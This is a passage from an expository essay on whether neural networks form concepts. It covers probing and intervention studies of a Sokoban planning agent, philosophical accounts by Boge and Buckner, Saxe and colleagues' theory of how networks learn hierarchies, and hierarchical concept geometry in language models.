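This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information, because a change counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle. The random changes also worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between random directions. Some of them may have worked by disrupting the agent's preference for the short route. In the third layer, such disruption can't explain much of the effect on boxes.

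However, the researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step, so it may have worked by continually blocking the agent's route. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for networks that predict how an environment will develop. A single change must produce the whole intended sequence, and its effects must differ from those of a change aimed at the wrong target. The Sokoban agent might pass such a test, since its plan for the rest of the route also changed in the examples shown.

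Further evidence comes from the agent's training, during which Bush and colleagues tested a version of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The versions with more readable plans also gained more from extra time to think. The researchers conclude that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, because it consists mainly of examples of abandoned routes. Even so, the study shows that an agent designed to be model-free can learn to predict where its actions will lead.

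### Concepts that depend on what the agent will do

McGrath and colleagues' concepts depend only on the chess position. For example, whether a player has both bishops doesn't depend on whose turn it is. The Sokoban concepts also depend on which agent is playing. A box might leave a particular square to the left when one agent plays, while no box ever leaves that square when another does. The labels also change during play, since each one describes the next visit or push.

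Bush and colleagues defined the concepts this way because they were looking for plans. A plan has to represent what the agent will do, which a description of the board alone leaves out. They chose concepts about single squares because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours.

Like value, the Sokoban concepts depend on the policy, but their labels preserve much more information about what will happen. For example, two squares on different routes may belong to equally good solutions, and the labels still record that a box will leave one to the left and the other upwards.

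The Sokoban agent's labels concern only its own future, so they are not concepts if concepts must sort things by how they are independently of the thinker. But that requirement would also exclude many human concepts. For example, a nurse can sort the rooms on a ward by whether she still has to visit them, which depends on what she is going to do. She can also sort them by whether a colleague still has to visit them, so her concept of visiting a room applies to other people too. No test has shown that the agent can do the same for another agent.

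The chess and Sokoban representations also differ in what happens when researchers change them. If researchers make a chess network represent a bishop that isn't there, its representation of the board is wrong. But if they make the Sokoban agent represent that a box will go the long way round, the agent pushes it that way, which makes the representation correct. On Millikan's view, intentions work like this, since they both describe a future and help to bring it about.

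An agent's internal activity determines its next move, so it must contain information about that move. A probe that could predict only the next move would therefore not be very interesting. The Sokoban probes are informative because they predict pushes many moves ahead, on squares the agent has not yet reached.

### What the experimenter brings

In the AlphaZero and Sokoban studies with probes, the researchers chose the concepts in advance. A high score shows that a network's activity matches their labels, but more than one concept may fit the same labels. If every charger in the hospital has a green light, a probe for "charger next door" might be detecting "green light next door". Testing the probe on new rooms doesn't help if their chargers have green lights too. Researchers would need rooms with only one of the two, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from its usual place.

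A low score is just as hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks the square of any queen it can capture. A probe limited to a few activations would learn to check the squares where these captures happen most often and miss the rest, so it would score low even though the network's activations contain all the information.

Schut and colleagues don't choose the labels, but they look only for directions, so they still assume that concepts take that form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that no result could count against this assumption if researchers use it to justify linear methods, never try non-linear ones, and don't specify which feature and layer they mean. The survey doesn't show that the assumption is false, and adding the Sokoban directions would hardly have worked so well if the agent had encoded its plans in a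 completely different way.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tests more specific assumptions about the form of concepts, using a model that predicts moves in a board game. A simple probe has a separate direction for every combination of a square and its contents. The paper's probes instead build each combination from one list of numbers for the square and another for the contents. To test this, the researchers swap one combination for another inside the model and check whether its predicted moves change to match the new board. This kind of probe can show whether a representation has reusable parts, which a single direction for "charger next door" can't.

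Behaviour can also be difficult to score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. In one test, the researchers insert activity from one task while the robot performs another, then measure which task its movements resemble more closely. For one model, 60 per cent of the steps did not clearly resemble one task more than the other. The results in Sokoban are much clearer because it is easy to see which route the agent took.

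### Concepts or stand-ins

Even a representation that the agent uses may not be a concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that deep networks develop "functional concept proxies". A functional concept proxy for a set of tasks has the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks, but lacks that role in at least one other task.

Boge starts from a modest account, in which concepts are fairly stable but revisable representations that have some meaning and explain how people and animals succeed at cognitive tasks. He doubts that networks have them, for two reasons. First, mental representation may require consciousness, and he sees little evidence of consciousness in present systems. Second, people can enrich a concept indefinitely by connecting it with others. A biology student may start with a vague idea of epigenetics and later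 link it to diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one measure of error can do the same.

The argument from consciousness depends on a disputed premise, and Boge accepts that many philosophers allow for unconscious representations. His point about enrichment is more useful because researchers can test it. It also reveals a gap in the Sokoban study. The agent's plans work very well for getting boxes onto targets, but the experiments don't show whether the agent could connect those plans with anything else, such as a new goal of keeping one box away from a target.

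Interventions can show that an agent uses the information a probe has found. This doesn't refute Boge, because a stand-in for a concept also affects behaviour. In all of CoinRun's training levels, the agent's response to the end of the level worked like a concept of the coin, and intervening on that response might have had the same effect as intervening on a concept of the coin. The difference appeared only when the coin moved. Researchers therefore have to change the task as well as the agent's internal activity to distinguish a concept from a stand-in.

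Bush and colleagues showed the agent puzzles with extra boxes and targets, puzzles in which walls appeared or vanished, and puzzles without the agent in them. In their examples, the agent still formed sensible plans, but all these puzzles had the same goal as in training.

Boge's definition counts a representation as a mere proxy only if it fails in some task, but it is easy to find tasks that a simple program fails for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a Sokoban agent can't discuss its plans because it can't produce words. A failure is evidence of a mere proxy only if someone with the concept and the same means of acting would have succeeded.

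The title of Boge's paper alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Boge is at least as worried about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a real pattern that people have no concept for. AlphaZero may be an example. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn to use such a pattern before they can describe it.

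On the modest accounts, the Sokoban agent has the best claim of the three cases to having concepts. Boge cites Newen and Bartels, who think that having a concept of a colour requires at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colours. The agent's directions contrast with one another, and each can combine with any square. The probe reads "left" the same way at every square, so an agent that can represent a box going left from one square and up from another can also represent it going up from the first and left from the second. This is a limited form of the recombination that Evans requires, and it is easier for this agent because its network applies the same weights at every square.

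The Sokoban agent also seems able to represent a route and then abandon it before taking a step, which Ried and colleagues' agent couldn't do with its labels for mass and charge. The Sokoban agent also partly meets Camp's condition of stimulus independence, because it represents pushes that haven't happened yet, though only on the board in front of it.

It fits Machery's definition much less well, because it uses its plans only to choose moves. The AlphaZero probes don't show that the network uses what they detect, so their findings count as concepts only on accounts that define a concept as a readable way of sorting positions. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found meet the researchers' own standard, because another network could learn them and apply them to new positions. But the student network used them for the same purpose as its teacher, to find AlphaZero's move.

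## Layers of features and levels of category

In the AlphaZero probing experiments, different chess concepts were easiest to read in different layers. People often claim more broadly that a deep network contains a hierarchy of concepts, with simple ones near the input and abstract ones near the output. But "hierarchy" can mean several things here.

| Hierarchy | Example | How the levels are related |
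|---|---|---|
| Parts and wholes | Edge, wheel, car | A wheel is part of a car |
| Kinds | Terrier, dog, animal | Every terrier is a dog |
| Steps in a plan | Turn, leave the room, reach the exit | Leaving the room is a step towards reaching the exit |

These relations support different inferences. A terrier is a kind of animal, so it needs food, as all animals do. A wheel is part of a car, so an agent that treated it as a kind of car would wrongly conclude that it needs fuel. The steps of a plan also happen in order, whereas a category and its subcategories have no sequence.

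Depth itself means only that each layer works from the results of the layer before. In image networks, units in later layers also depend on larger parts of the image. If each unit takes input from a patch three units wide in the layer below, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch three pixels wide, one in the second layer on five pixels, and one in the third on seven. A network is therefore likely to represent wheels in earlier layers than whole cars, which take up more of the image.

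A network can calculate its outputs for "terrier", "dog" and "animal" from the same layer, so it doesn't need to spread kinds over layers in this way. A later layer also doesn't have to represent a later step in a plan. Depth isn't strictly necessary even for parts and wholes, because a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, though it might be impossible to train in practice.

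### From edges to cars

A *convolutional network* repeatedly detects features and then discards some of the information about their positions. It detects features with *filters*, small sets of weights that it applies at every position in the image. Many of these networks reduce the effect of small shifts with *max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood.

For example, a filter might scan a row of five pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. It subtracts each pixel from the next and sets negative results to zero, so it responds where the row gets brighter. Pooling then keeps the larger response from each pair.

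| Pixels | Filter's responses | After pooling | After pooling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 |

After one round of pooling, the first two rows look the same. After two rounds, all three rows look the same, and the result shows only that there is an edge somewhere. A later filter can use results like these to find a wheel without a separate detector for every exact arrangement of edges.

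In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that this process is the kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers needed but couldn't explain. John Locke thought that people form general ideas from particular examples. Because triangles can be equilateral or scalene, he wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, and he and David Hume proposed instead that people reason about triangles by letting particular triangles stand for the rest. This doesn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

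Buckner calls his solution *transformational abstraction*. Each layer changes which images are close together. Compared pixel by pixel, a small triangle may be closer to a small square than to a large triangle. After several layers, the triangles are closer to one another than to the squares. The general idea of a triangle is then a region that contains many triangles, not a picture of one, so it doesn't have to be equilateral and scalene at once. To answer Hume's question, Buckner points to networks that work in the opposite direction and generate new pictures of chairs from an abstract representation.

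This is a good solution to Locke's puzzle but a less convincing one to Hume's. A network that can draw plausible chairs may still be unable to pick out the examples that would test a general claim about chairs. Buckner also cites evidence that an object's position and size are easier to decode from the deepest layers of some networks than from the raw image. This kind of abstraction therefore reorganises information about particular examples rather than simply discarding it.

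Buckner defines abstraction relative to a task. One representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that the task requires a network to ignore. A network that recognizes chairs should ignore where a chair stands in a photograph, but a network that plays Breakout must track the position of the ball. Zahavy and colleagues note that reinforcement learning networks such as DQN lack pooling layers. They suggest the reason is that states that look alike may need different actions or be many steps apart. DQN therefore has the filters that Buckner describes but not the pooling, which is a major part of his account.

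If the task is to predict value, a group of screens that look different but all have a value of 8 also counts as highly abstract under Buckner's definition, because their differences don't matter for the prediction. But being abstract in this sense doesn't make the group a concept of anything on the screen.

Prototype theory explains how people recognise a car by its features, so, at least for vision, it needs a hierarchy of parts and wholes to detect those features. The recombination accounts need a different sort of part, the concepts that make up a thought. The thought that the car is red contains the concepts CAR and RED, but not WHEEL. A network can therefore have detailed detectors for edges, wheels and cars and still fail Evans's generality constraint.

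### From similar pictures to objects

Edmund Husserl argued that similarity can't explain general ideas, because things are always similar in a particular respect. A red triangle is like a red square in colour and like a blue triangle in shape. To get the idea of a triangle from examples, a thinker has to compare their shapes, and so seems to need the idea of shape already. Explaining the idea of shape by similarity raises the same problem.

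W. V. Quine argued that a child may say "apple" whenever there is some apple around without being able to tell one apple from two, or to ask whether this is the apple that was here yesterday. In his view, the child needs words such as "same" and "another", plurals and pronouns to make these distinctions. A network that groups pictures of chairs may likewise respond to something chair-like without representing a chair as a particular object.

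The best reply to Husserl is that a learner can compare things by shape without first having the idea of shape. If a network is corrected whenever it calls a square a triangle, its weights will change until shape makes more difference than colour. Nor does someone have to supply the categories in advance. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a network that predicts the features of individual items and learns at the same time which items belong together and which features matter. They show that it can find a category of K_o items and K_f features in a world of N_o items and N_f features if

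C = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is greater than 1. Here p is how often members of the category have its features, and q is how often those features turn up elsewhere. If the first fraction is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features has a C of about 1.26, so the network can learn it.

This doesn't answer Quine. A network may draw a box around each chair in a photograph, and so tell two chairs from one, but it may have no way of representing that the chair in the next photograph is the same one. Buckner replies that he claims only that convolutional networks form subjective representations of categories. He does not claim that they have concepts in Gottlob Frege's sense, which different thinkers can share and which have objective standards of correctness. This reply is fair, but it means that transformational abstraction explains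 at most one part of the concept of an object.

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Buckner defends a "moderate" empiricism, which allows the mind to start with plenty of general-purpose equipment but no innate concepts or theories. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on the book, he now divides cognitive work between modules for abilities such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are supposed to help explain how thinkers combine ideas.

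The commentary gives reasons to doubt that they can, citing tests of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP was right more than 92 per cent of the time on descriptions like "red cube", but only 31.4 per cent on new combinations of two coloured objects. It scored zero on new cases of one object behind or beside another. CLIP dates from 2021, so these tests are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a network can recognise the objects in a picture and still fail to represent how those objects are related.

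### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues also explain why a network may learn broad kinds before narrow ones. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer and is linear, so it only multiplies by weights and adds. It can therefore calculate only what a network without a hidden layer can, but it learns in a different order.

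We can extend their example to show this. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. In addition, the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

How fast the network learns a distinction depends on the distinction's strength, s. To find s for the distinction between animals and plants, we give each animal a score of ½ and each plant a score of −½. For each property, we then add up the scores of the items that have it. The total is 1 for moving, −1 for having roots, 0 for growing, and ½ or −½ for each of the other four properties. The squares of these totals add up to 3, and s is the square root of this sum, or about 1.73.

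If the network starts with very little knowledge, measured by a small number ε, the time it takes to learn the distinction is roughly

t = (1/s) × ln(s/ε)

in units that depend on the learning rate. Without the hidden layer, the time is just ln(s/ε). The table uses ε = 0.01.

| What the network learns | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
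| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A network with a hidden layer learns the broad distinction well before the narrow ones, while a network without one learns them all at about the same time. In the network with a hidden layer, the signal passes through two sets of weights, and each set grows faster as the other gets larger, so the network learns strong distinctions earlier.

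The order of learning can produce temporary mistakes. When the network has learned what all four items have in common and how animals differ from plants, but can't yet tell the canary from the salmon, it gives "the salmon can fly" a score of 0.5. The score falls to zero once the network can tell the two apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from experience. A network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes.

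Learning to separate the animals also changes how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose the network learns that the canary has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, so that the canary scores 1 for it. While the network still represents the canary and the salmon alike, the salmon also scores 1 and the oak scores 0.21. After it has learned to separate the two animals, the salmon scores 0.37 and the oak scores 0.14. Children's inferences also tend to become more specific as they get older.

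This matters for the theory account of concepts, in which a child who learns something about canaries has to work out which other animals it applies to. The classical theory also needs a hierarchy of kinds, because definitions often give a broader kind and what sets the narrower one apart, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man". But the network only predicts properties. It doesn't represent that every canary is an animal, or why animals move.

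The hierarchy also comes from the data. When the items form a ring or a grid instead of a tree, the network learns that structure. The network represents all the levels of the tree in the same hidden layer, so a category's level doesn't correspond to a layer.

The result seems to conflict with Eleanor Rosch's work on the *basic level*. People usually call a terrier a dog rather than a terrier or an animal, and they learn and verify names faster at this middle level. Saxe and colleagues point out that children who can't yet talk provide most of the evidence that broad distinctions come first, while the naming tests involve older participants. But when the data form a simple tree, their theory always favours the broadest categories. It favours the middle level only if they assume that categories there, such as birds and fish, are especially unlike one another.

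For a game-playing agent, the most useful level of category may depend on how the game awards points. In Seaquest, sharks and enemy submarines are worth the same number of points, so "enemy" could be more useful than either narrower category. Researchers could test this by checking whether the network represents sharks and submarines differently.

### Broader and narrower categories in language models

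In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) looked for narrower categories within broader ones in language models. They estimated a vector, or list of numbers, for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They tested these in Google's Gemma, and the published version also covers LLaMA-3.

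They predicted that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one should be at right angles to the broad concept's vector. For example, if the vector for "animal" is (3, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (3, 2), the step between them is (0, 2). Moving along this step makes the representation more bird-like without making it more or less animal-like. They also predicted that three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, should form the corners of a triangle, and that larger sets should form the corners of a similar figure in more dimensions. Their measurements supported both predictions.

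*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, objects that these patterns appear practically everywhere, even for concepts where they shouldn't. An earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, presents experiments to support this.

For example, suppose there are 100 words for animals, 10 of which are words for birds, and that every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so the words are all equally unrelated. If the vector for a concept is the average over its words, the dot product of "animal" with itself is 1/100, and so is the dot product of "animal" with "bird". The vector from "animal" to "bird" is therefore at right angles to "animal". The same would be true of any 100 words and any 10 of them. Park and colleagues don't use plain averages, but the example shows that right angles alone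 are weak evidence that a model has organised words by meaning.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a different explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In a small tree of organisms, each extra step between two words reduces their normalised co-occurrence to about 29 per cent of its previous level. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence falls with distance in this way, the directions in which the word vectors vary most separate broad branches, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. For example, one direction separates plants from animals, and another with less variation separates birds from fish.

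They found this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns vectors from which words occur together, and in the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its next word. Both matched the theory much better than they did when the words were shuffled. Using only the co-occurrence model, they also approximately reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues found. The pattern disappeared when they paired concepts with the wrong broader category. But a wrong category usually doesn't contain the narrower concept's words, so this control doesn't rule out the effect of averaging.

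Their result suggests that a language model can arrange words in this way without a special mechanism for kinds, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the arrangement. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested this in the intermediate layers of four models. They learned a mapping from a model's representation of an item to its representation of the category above, and used it to find a direction for each category. They tested the method on branches left out of its training, such as Asia and Africa when it had learned from the other continents.

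In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right category 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers subtracted the direction for the right category and added the direction for a wrong one, the model came to favour the wrong one in 56 per cent of cases. Random directions almost never had this effect. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right category for about 80 per cent of organisms but changed the model's answer for only 12 per cent. Researchers can thus read a category from a model without having found the direction that controls its answers.

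They also tested whether a change at one level affects the levels above. For example, they changed the model's country for the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. When they tried such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the model kept the right region and continent 85 per cent of the time.

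This is better evidence of a connected hierarchy than right angles are, but it isn't what we would expect from step-by-step reasoning. The continent changed about twice as often as the country, so the model often can't have worked out the new continent from a new country. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the change spreads from level to level.

Their data also mix two of the hierarchies, since a dolphin is a kind of mammal but Tokyo is part of Japan. They found that the arrangements for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics had similar shapes, though in different parts of the model's representation space. We therefore can't tell from the shape whether a model represents kinds or parts, and would have to check its inferences. A model that distinguishes the two should infer that whatever is true of all mammals is true of dolphins, but not that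 a Japanese city has an emperor because Japan does.

### Options and stages of play

In reinforcement learning, an *option* is an action that extends over time. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state. For the hospital robot, "go to the lobby" could start in the storeroom or the corridor, move the robot east, and stop in the lobby.

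The value of an option that takes k steps is the discounted rewards along the way plus γᵏ times the value of the state where it ends. From the storeroom, "go to the lobby" takes two steps, brings no reward and ends in a state worth 5, so its value is 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. That is the same as before, but the robot now makes one decision instead of two. Options can also contain other options. For example, "reach the exit" might contain "leave the room".

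DQN has no built-in options. It chooses from the same basic moves at every step, and nothing in its design records that it is halfway through a longer task. Zahavy and colleagues nevertheless saw options in how it moved between clusters of screens. In Breakout, once the agent entered the clusters where it digs a tunnel, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Every recorded path to the later clusters then passed through the same small area of the map.

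The agent showed a similar pattern when refuelling in Seaquest. After it picked up a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then rose to the surface. It could enter this stage from two areas of the map, depending on how much oxygen it had, but it left through one. It hadn't learned the option perfectly, since it sometimes surfaced with oxygen to spare. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order, starting at the bottom left and crossing to the top right.

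The automatic methods that followed define a skill by the cluster where it starts and the cluster where it ends. In *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor sorted screens from Breakout and Pacman into 20 clusters per game and found that each cluster led to only a few others. One Breakout cluster, in which the agent dug the tunnel on the left of the screen, had one main exit. They call the study work in progress and say it lacks some planned measurements.

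These patterns show that the agent's play has stages, but not that the agent represents them as steps in a plan. Destroyed bricks don't come back during a screen, so any player's tunnel, once finished, will stay finished. The clustering method also makes stages more likely to appear, because it takes into account the screens just before and after each one.

A stage can also depend on more than the agent's position. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fetch a ball and return to the start. It crosses the same squares in both directions, so a map of its positions would mix the two journeys. The stages become clear only if the representation includes whether the agent has reached the ball. DQN could learn this distinction if the screen showed the difference, and it would be useful because the agent needs to move differently from the same square in each stage.

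Researchers could test whether "dig the tunnel" is a unit for the agent by changing the network activity associated with it and checking whether the agent switches to another complete behavior. The Sokoban interventions come closest to this, because they made an agent complete a different route. But the agent's plans in Sokoban describe moves on individual squares, and nobody has shown that it groups these moves into larger steps.

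This hierarchy matters most to accounts that tie concepts to deliberation. Someone who plans to leave a building can think about leaving the room before doing it, compare it with waiting for help, and use the same idea in another building. An option gives an agent a reusable unit of behaviour, but the option becomes part of deliberation only if the agent can also consider it without carrying it out.

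### What reward adds

Reward can help build a hierarchy of parts and wholes, because it determines which features DQN's filters learn to detect. But the network's design makes such a hierarchy likely with any training signal.

How the designers treat the score also affects what an agent learns. DQN's training limits every reward to between −1 and 1. In Seaquest, shooting an enemy earns at least 20 points and rescuing a diver can earn up to 1,000, but in training both count as 1. The agent also has to collect six divers before it gets any points for them, and it never collected more than two. Training therefore gave it little signal about what divers are for.

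Predicting a single value is a poor way to learn kinds. Suppose the canary and the oak each have a value of 10, and the salmon and the rose each have a value of 0. If Saxe and colleagues' network had to predict only this value, it would learn only one distinction, grouping the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. It would never learn to separate animals from plants.

Learning action values could produce a hierarchy of kinds, but only if different kinds call for different actions at several levels. If feeding brought a reward for both animals, watering for both plants, and opening a cage only for the canary, the rewards would form a tree much like the one in the table of properties. A deep linear network that learned the reward for every action would then tend to separate animals from plants first. DQN is not linear and may need other distinctions to calculate its values, but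 an Atari game has at most 18 actions and puts little pressure on the network to group things as a biologist would.

Reward is better suited to teaching steps in a plan, because the remaining steps affect how much reward the agent can still get. But it works badly when the first reward is too far away. According to Ben Zrihem and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues got better results than DQN on Montezuma's Revenge by specifying the larger steps by hand, as subgoals, and using reward to train an agent to choose among them.

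Language models, by contrast, learn most of their categories from text before they receive any reward, so reward can select a distinction they have already learned, such as the one between birds and fish.
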